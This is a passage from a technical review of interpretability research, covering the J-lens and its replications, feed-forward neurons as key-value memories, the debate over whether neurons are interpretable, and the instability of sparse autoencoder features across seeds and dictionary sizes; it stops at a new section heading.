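Anthropic asked Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work before publication. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it, but thinks the J-space only approximates this memory and expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Errors in the vectors should do more harm when researchers use the vectors to change activations than when they only read activations with them. Nanda therefore recommends the lens more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

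With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
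| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken concept |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Steps of an arithmetic problem | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most, because we would expect it if the vector for "France" simply contained some of "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, since the team had to choose ones that Qwen could answer. Mistakes in the experiments, or Qwen being a weaker model than Claude, might also explain the failures. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated, but the evidence that the J-space carries unspoken steps of reasoning is clearly better for Claude than for Qwen.

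An independent test of the J-lens on GPT-2 had a more negative result. On GPT-2 Small, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token in all eleven layers tested. On GPT-2 Medium, it was better in one layer out of 23, by a single rank. Using more data and leaving out the first tokens of each text didn't reverse the result.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that in Claude, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. They argue that this is a strength, because a lens that predicts the output tends to miss the steps before it. The J-lens averages over effects on future tokens, so it is harder to explain why it also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. Neither test involved searching for unspoken concepts or splitting activations into a J-space part and a remainder. The GPT-2 results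 are good evidence against using the J-lens as a better predictor of upcoming text in small models, but they are little evidence about whether the J-space exists in large ones.

More tests should follow, because the method takes little compute. *JLence* is a reimplementation that runs on a laptop for four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its computed Jacobians match the effects of actual small changes to within 1–2%. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets anyone try the spider question on Qwen in a web browser.

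## How a network matches inputs against its own stored vectors

Sparse autoencoders and J-lens vectors are dictionaries that researchers construct after a model is trained. A transformer also has its own stored vectors in its feed-forward layers, and it compares every activation with them as part of its normal computation. Each feed-forward layer's output is an exact weighted sum of stored vectors, and we can record the coefficients by running the model.

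### A feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

In the simplest kind of feed-forward layer, each neuron has two stored vectors. It compares the incoming activation with one of them, the key k, and adds a multiple of the other, the value v, to the residual stream. For an incoming activation x, the layer's output is

a1·v1 + a2·v2 + …, with ai = ReLU(⟨x, ki⟩ + bi)

where ai is the activation of neuron i and bi is its bias. The keys act as probe vectors, the values as a dictionary, and the neurons' activations as a code. If the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the biases are zero and x = (2.2, 1.6), the activations are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, and the layer adds 2.2·v1 + 1.6·v2 + 2.6·v3.

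A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer, but its decoder has to reconstruct the encoder's input. A feed-forward layer computes a new vector instead, so a neuron's key and value can point in unrelated directions. For example, the key could match mentions of the Eiffel Tower while the value makes "Paris" more likely.

In each layer of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Their value vectors are therefore overcomplete, and many different codes would give the same output. But we don't have to search for a code, because the network has already computed one, which we can read from the neurons' activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express the whole residual stream as a running sum. The sum starts with the token's row in the input table, and each layer adds its attention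 output and its feed-forward output.

### Gated neurons

Most current language models use a gated design, commonly SwiGLU. Each neuron compares x with two vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and multiplies the results:

ai = SiLU(⟨x, gi⟩) × ⟨x, ui⟩, with SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

For the whole layer, this is

output = W_down(SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The gate vectors are the rows of W_gate, the up vectors are the rows of W_up, and the values are the columns of W_down.

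SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, but dips to about −0.28 in between. A gated neuron multiplies SiLU's output by a second number, and either factor can be negative. The neuron's activation is therefore positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, and negative when their signs differ. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, point out that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions.

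| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron responds, and the up reading determines the sign of its activation. A negative activation subtracts the value vector from the residual stream, so one neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

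### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Mor Geva, Roei Schuster, Jonathan Berant and Omer Levy proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Such a memory compares a query with every key and returns each value in proportion to how well its key matches.

To test this, they sampled keys from every layer of a 16-layer language model and collected the training passages that activated each key most strongly. People who read the passages found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Passages for a key in the lower layers often ended in the same words, while those for a key in the upper layers more often shared a topic.

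The researchers also multiplied the values by the model's output matrix, much as the logit lens does with activations. In the upper layers, the token that a value promoted most was the next token of the key's best-matching passage in only a few per cent of cases, but this was far more often than chance would predict.

In a memory of this kind, many neurons are active at once, and the layer adds up their values rather than returning a single record. Geva and colleagues found that the token the whole layer promoted most was usually not the top token of any individual neuron. Even if we can interpret every neuron, we may still have to work out how their contributions combine.

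### Attention as retrieval from an associative memory

Attention layers also match a vector against stored ones, but these come from the current text instead of the weights. The layer computes a key and a value for each token position. It then compares a query q, computed at the current position, with the keys of all the positions so far:

output = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + …, with wj = exp(β⟨q, kj⟩) / (exp(β⟨q, k1⟩) + exp(β⟨q, k2⟩) + …)

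This formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. In a standard transformer, β is one divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key.

The same formula appears in a model of memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that completes damaged patterns. It starts from a partial or noisy pattern and updates it repeatedly until it settles on a stored one. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues extended this idea in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) to patterns made of continuous numbers. Their update replaces q with the weighted average of the stored patterns, w1·k1 + w2·k2 + …, using the softmax weights above. Repeated updates move q towards a low point of the energy

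E(q) = ½⟨q, q⟩ − (1/β)·log(exp(β⟨q, k1⟩) + exp(β⟨q, k2⟩) + …)

Attention performs one such update, except that it returns values where the Hopfield network returns keys.

For example, suppose the stored patterns are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the query is (2.2, 1.6). With β = 10, the weights are 0.02, 0.00 and 0.98, so one update gives (0.61, 0.79), which is almost exactly d3. With β = 1, the weights are 0.33, 0.18 and 0.49, so one update gives (0.62, 0.57), a blend of all three patterns.

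Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of patterns such a memory can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the patterns are far enough apart, a single update brings the network very close to the right one. If several patterns are similar, the network can settle on their average instead.

### Matching without a search

Matching pursuit subtracts each match before finding the next, but neither kind of layer does this. All the neurons in a feed-forward layer receive the same x. In our example, a neuron whose key is d2 therefore responds even though feature 2 is absent, which is the same mistake a one-pass encoder makes, and nothing within the layer corrects it.

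Keys in attention compete for weight, so a high score for one key lowers the weights of all the others, even those perpendicular to it. In matching pursuit, by contrast, picking a direction doesn't change the inner products of directions perpendicular to it. Attention also can't return the code (1, 0, 2), because its weights must add up to 1. It finds the stored vector that best matches the query, or an average of several, whereas sparse coding finds several vectors that together rebuild the query.

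Later layers can correct earlier ones, because each reads a residual stream that already contains the earlier layers' outputs. Suppose the three neurons in our example have the values −0.5·d1, −0.5·d2 and −0.5·d3. The layer then subtracts 1.1·d1 + 0.8·d2 + 1.3·d3 from x, which leaves a true residual of (0.32, −0.24). Its inner product with d2 is −0.24, so a neuron in the next layer with the key −d2 would respond and could lower the estimate for feature 2.

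A stack of layers could carry out iterative soft thresholding this way, one round per layer. It would also have to write its estimates elsewhere in the stream, or subtracting them would lose the information. It might run out of layers, because the method took 66 rounds to remove feature 2 from our example, and a large language model has about that many layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks this kind of error correction is probably not worthwhile for a network.

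### Recording the right numbers

If a feed-forward layer already has a dictionary and a code, researchers might not need to train a sparse autoencoder to learn another. They started using sparse autoencoders because individual neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in 2026 several groups argued that this was largely mistaken.

To find which parts of a model cause a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that is enough to produce it. Arora and colleagues found one reason neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons with autoencoder features. The earlier work had used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector, while Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations. Each entry of the output vector is a sum over all the neurons, and there is no more reason to expect it to be meaningful than any other direction in the residual stream.

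Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and set the rest to their average activations. Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those made of output entries.

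With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. The neuron circuits were therefore about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. They also needed no extra term for reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the model.

However, the sentences follow a few fixed templates, and setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever it contributes to every sentence. The 200 neurons explain only the choice between two verb forms, which is a small part of what the model does with the sentence.

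### The classic examples reread

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that networks rarely or never pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the evidence that persuaded many researchers that they do. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another part of the network, a car feature seemed to be stored across several dog neurons for later layers to recover.

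Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the essay, gives the new interpretations. The "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including many cars. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed face of a fox and to jets of water from a fireboat, and round shapes such as wheels inhibit it. The original researchers relied on synthetic images optimised to activate a neuron, and these tended to fill with fur and whiskers because the training data contained so many animals.

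The essay attributes most of the remaining cases to what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's range grows by small, reasonable steps. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

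This explanation works well when we can watch a neuron develop during training. But a researcher who looks for a shared theme after the fact will often find one, because almost any two things have something in common. The V-shape interpretation is persuasive because it also predicts what else will activate the neuron and what will inhibit it. It would be harder to find such a theme for the neuron Bricken and colleagues describe, which responds to both academic citations and Korean text.

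Cammarata also retrained one layer of InceptionV1 with 10 neurons instead of 480. If networks cope with a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, this layer should do so. According to 高, all ten neurons had clear meanings, but broader ones than the original neurons had. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

The result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures, but the theory of superposition doesn't predict that it always does. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks without room for a group of correlated features could merge them into one general direction. Curves at neighbouring angles are correlated, so a general curve neuron is compatible with both accounts. A layer with many rare, unrelated features would be a better test.

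### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the poles mainly do one job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and the researchers can't yet explain the other 2–4%. By comparison, the human rater in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a small one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

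The 90% figure counts each pole separately, so a neuron with two unrelated poles could count as having a single function at each one. The figure also depends on what counts as a single function and whether weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, activates strongly for mentions of Trump, but also weakly for MAGA hats and his associates. Cammarata regards the figure as a rough guide and warns against relying on its exact value.

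Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed up with more systematic tests at Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 natural-log units per token, this would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The code is therefore fairly sparse, but sparsity doesn't show whether the active neurons mean anything.

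To find out what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons really do have several unrelated functions. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

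| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and use the predictions in place of the real ones | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a description that names only the right general topic can often rule out random text. Writing text that activates a neuron is harder, but a description could still pass if it captured one of the neuron's functions and missed a second, unrelated one. The token-by-token test is the most demanding of the three because it requires the right activation strength at the right token, but it covers only strong activations.

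testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results rest on. People want to understand networks partly so that they can anticipate unusual behaviour, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may not help with that. The post suggests testing them on random words, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

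### What a neuron adds

Most studies examine which inputs activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to read a neuron's value, which is what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" through its negative pole, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

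In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' average of 3.6 patterns per key, because a key can match several kinds of text while the value has the same effect in all of them. However, the 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which might miss the second contribution if a neuron contributed "John" together with something that has no token.

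Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so we can treat the values from many layers as parts of one dictionary. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons, without any extra training, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' value vectors worked about as well for steering as trained vectors.

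### Larger models need more neurons per token

The Goodfire sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token if the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

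| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These totals cover all layers. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, almost as many as the 5,376 dimensions of its residual stream. Sparse autoencoders typically use 50 to 100 features at a time. The two figures are for reconstructions of different accuracy, but they suggest that describing an activation takes many more neurons than autoencoder features.

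The measurement probably overstates how many neurons matter, because it ranks them by activation size. A neuron with a large activation but a short value vector may contribute little to the output. Ranking neurons by their effect on the output might show that fewer matter.

The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when we count all its neurons. It has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. With those neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%.

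The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly texts about sport, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in sport. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The group hasn't yet repeated this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

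Counting active neurons doesn't test Cammarata's 90% figure, because it doesn't reveal what any of them mean. The group says it plans a separate study of that claim. But an explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token would be too long to read even if every neuron had a clear label. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons show that the list can be much shorter for a narrow question about one behaviour.

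### Readable neurons and superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that whether neurons are readable is a separate question from whether a network uses superposition. In Thorpe's mixed code, for example, two units together represent green, so a researcher who examined the units one at a time could describe each one well and never find green.

Reinterpreting the car and dog neurons removes an argument for superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent. To rule it out in a feed-forward layer, researchers would need evidence that the layer represents no more features than it has neurons. They could try to predict everything later layers use from the descriptions of individual neurons, and check whether combinations of neurons carry anything further. They could also decompose the layer completely and count the parts. Linsefors cites such a count,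 where a method for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. This is relevant evidence, provided the method found all the parts.

According to 高, Cammarata also found that features from sparse autoencoders responded to a range of inputs several times as broad as the original neurons' range. If this holds up, those features are poor candidates for the finer units that neurons supposedly mix together. But failing to extract hidden features with one method doesn't prove that none exist.

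Superposition in the residual stream has to be tested separately. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to the same 5,376 dimensions. If most of them wrote a distinct feature that later layers could read, the stream would hold far more features than dimensions, which is superposition by definition. Cammarata's findings could therefore make superposition in the stream more likely, unless many neurons write the same features. Linsefors similarly expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because it is much more needed there.

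Sharing the stream also limits how much we can learn from readable neurons. The connection from an earlier neuron to a later one is the inner product of the earlier neuron's value with the later neuron's key. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.014, so almost every pair of neurons has some connection, whether or not the network uses it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They argue that these weights would remain a problem even with a perfect set of features. We therefore can't conclude that one neuron affects another in practice just because we know what both mean and that they are connected.

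## Testing whether the recovered features are stable and real

Very different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well, and an autoencoder that reconstructs them well has found only one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which an autoencoder has so many directions that one lies close to every possible activation. It could then reconstruct each activation from a single coefficient. The code would be as sparse as possible and the error close to zero, but the dictionary would have no structure to learn from.

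Reconstruction error also stops improving long before dictionaries from different training runs agree. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares autoencoders trained separately on a small transformer that had learned an arithmetic task. Their reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when their dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, by which time the average cosine similarity (the inner product of vectors of length one) between a direction and its closest match in another run was 0.73.

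### The same data with a different random seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If the dictionary it learns reflects the network, changing the seed should change the dictionary little. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with autoencoders that had different seeds but were trained on the same activations in the same order. It paired the features of two runs one to one, once by probe vector and once by feature direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

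By this test, two runs on a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features, they shared only 30%. Even with nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

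In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. They compared only feature directions and let several features share a match, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at around 8%.

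Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. They did this to make the comparison fair, because the unstable features were active less than half as often. Explanations of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often, and phrases less often, than explanations of stable features did.

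Some of this instability has a simple geometric cause. Three directions spaced evenly around a plane can reproduce any point in it with nonnegative coefficients. They still can if all three are turned by the same angle, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the original set from the turned one. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Features outside the plane recurred in nearly every run, but those inside it recurred in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features also lay mostly in a smaller subspace that was similar from run to run. Separate runs may therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different features, though the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

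### When the most important features are the least stable

Delisle and Tan found an exception to the rule that stable features matter more. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five models with extreme activations, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

These models have one principal direction that accounts for nearly all the variance, and an autoencoder can reconstruct it in many ways. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and an activation contains it at strength 1. The autoencoder could use a single feature that points along it, or two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 0.625, whose second entries cancel. Removing the first of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.375), which has a sideways component that was not in the original activation. Delisle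 and Tan found in four models that removing only the sideways part of a feature's contribution did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

An L1 penalty favours the single feature, because its coefficient is 1 while the pair's coefficients add up to 1.25. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred across seeds rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Removing the dominant direction before training also made most of the top 50 recur, but even then only 44–68% of features recurred across the whole dictionary. The dominant direction therefore explains the strange ranking but not the ordinary differences between seeds.

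In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of the features of a standard ReLU autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty alone were unstable, compared with 9.8% for a TopK autoencoder. But with about the same number of active features, the ReLU autoencoder explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

### Feature splitting

The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

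Researchers tested whether dictionaries were complete by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error fell, it had been missing information that the added feature represented. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and was now counting it twice. The researchers found many features of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

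To see whether features could be broken down, researchers trained a second autoencoder, using the first one's feature directions as input in place of activations. It split a direction for Einstein into several directions, including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. The directions it found resembled features learned by autoencoders with smaller dictionaries.

Sparsity can encourage such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a blue square with two active directions. A larger dictionary of nine, one for each coloured shape, needs only one active direction. Its features are less basic, but its codes are sparser. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

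### Features from random networks

Autoencoders can find interpretable features even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For Pythia 6.9B, these judgments scored about as high with random weights as with trained ones.

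A control experiment suggests why features from random networks can score above chance. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. A random network normally starts from the same vector each time "cat" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word without the network having learned anything about cats. In random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they responded to more varied tokens in later layers. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, which is consistent with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer transformer.

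When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, many feature explanations still scored well, but few features recurred across seeds. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that a language model learned a feature in training, and checking whether the feature recurs across seeds is a better test.

### What reconstruction costs the model

Replacing activations with their reconstructions makes a model's predictions worse. A common score compares this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

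loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, and the loss with zeros is 12. The score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%. It is this high only because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros practically destroys the model.

Training compute is a better measure of how much the reconstruction loses, because a small improvement in loss can take a great deal more compute. Suppose that no model could get below a loss of 1.7, and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above that level. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 would then take about thirty times as much compute. The reconstruction that "recovered 98%" would therefore have cancelled the benefit of about 97% of the model's training compute.

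In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The result covers only that layer, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models.

For the newer Gemma 3 autoencoders, McDougall and colleagues instead report how much the loss increases. The increase is consistently larger for the residual stream than for the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. The same increase generally undoes the benefit of more compute in a stronger model, because less avoidable loss remains. Handling the dominant direction separately during training let Delisle and Tan reduce the damage to predictions by up to 44%.

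The missing part also makes it harder to explain behaviour through features. Researchers have to include the reconstruction error as an extra component of the explanation, and *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) notes that it is often among the most important.

### The theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that unstable dictionaries are compatible with a fixed set of real features. Their theory starts from one postulate. Every activation is exactly x = Dz, where D has M directions, no coefficient is negative and at most K are nonzero. The dictionary must also satisfy

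‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some positive constant γ and every v with at most 2K nonzero coefficients. This is half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that each activation has only one code with at most K active features. Peng and colleagues call these directions and features atomic.

Their first theorem compares this dictionary with any other that also meets the length condition and reproduces every activation exactly. If the inputs are rich enough:

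1. No dictionary of any size can manage with fewer than K active features per input.
2. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active features for some input.
3. A dictionary with M directions and a limit of K active features must be the atomic one, apart from the order of the features.

They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "pavement-tree" would describe this view efficiently. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word to take the pavement away, and would be better off with separate words for "tree" and "pavement".

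The proof links each atomic direction to the directions that the rival dictionary uses to reconstruct it. If the rival never needs 2K active features, Hall's theorem on matchings implies that each atomic direction can be paired with a different direction in the rival dictionary, which must therefore have at least M directions.

"Rich enough" is a demanding condition because every set of K features must occur together at many different relative strengths. In the example of the nine coloured shapes, one direction can represent every blue square if blue and square always have the same strength. But if their strengths vary independently, the possible activations fill part of a plane, and no single direction can reproduce them all.

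### Recovering the commonest features first

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. It assumes that the autoencoder allows the right number of active features and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. It also assumes that no feature occurs almost exclusively alongside another and that feature strengths vary smoothly.

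Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features after the m commonest. A dictionary of size m then approximately recovers every feature with

p ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. A larger dictionary should keep the common features of a smaller one and add to them.

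The guarantee is weak in practice. If the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the first √(m/C) features. Even if C were 1, it would cover only about 362 features for a dictionary of 131,072. The autoencoders that Peng and colleagues trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share.

A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "dog" is active only when a general one such as "pet" is. Here the directions are no longer unique. For example,

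1·d(pet) + 1·d(dog) = 2·d(pet) + 1·(d(dog) − d(pet))

Both codes use two features, and each feature is active on the same inputs as before. The theorem therefore guarantees that a large enough dictionary recovers which inputs activate the general and specific features, but not the features' exact directions.

### Three predictions

From these theorems, Peng and colleagues derived three predictions:

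1. Many features of a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries from different datasets should share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries should contain general and specific features together, so a general feature that splits should eventually return.

One test used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

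To test the first prediction, the researchers checked whether features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in larger ones. About 73% of the directions from the Gemini model and 69% of those from the Nemotron model had matches at all five larger sizes. When the researchers compared the texts that activated the features instead of the directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

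These matches can't be coincidences, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The result is therefore good evidence that a core of common features is stable, but weak evidence about the rare features that make up most of a large dictionary. The theory doesn't guarantee that those rare features are stable either.

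To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across each pair of collections. For PCA, the share was mostly around zero and never above 15%. Some pairs shared texts, but this was equally true for PCA. Part of the mismatch may also come from the random seed, since Paulo and Belrose found overlaps of only 30–42% between dictionaries trained on the same data.

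PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat because its directions depend heavily on the dataset. Comparing against ICA, or against sparse autoencoders trained on a network with random weights, would be a harder test.

### General features that vanish and return

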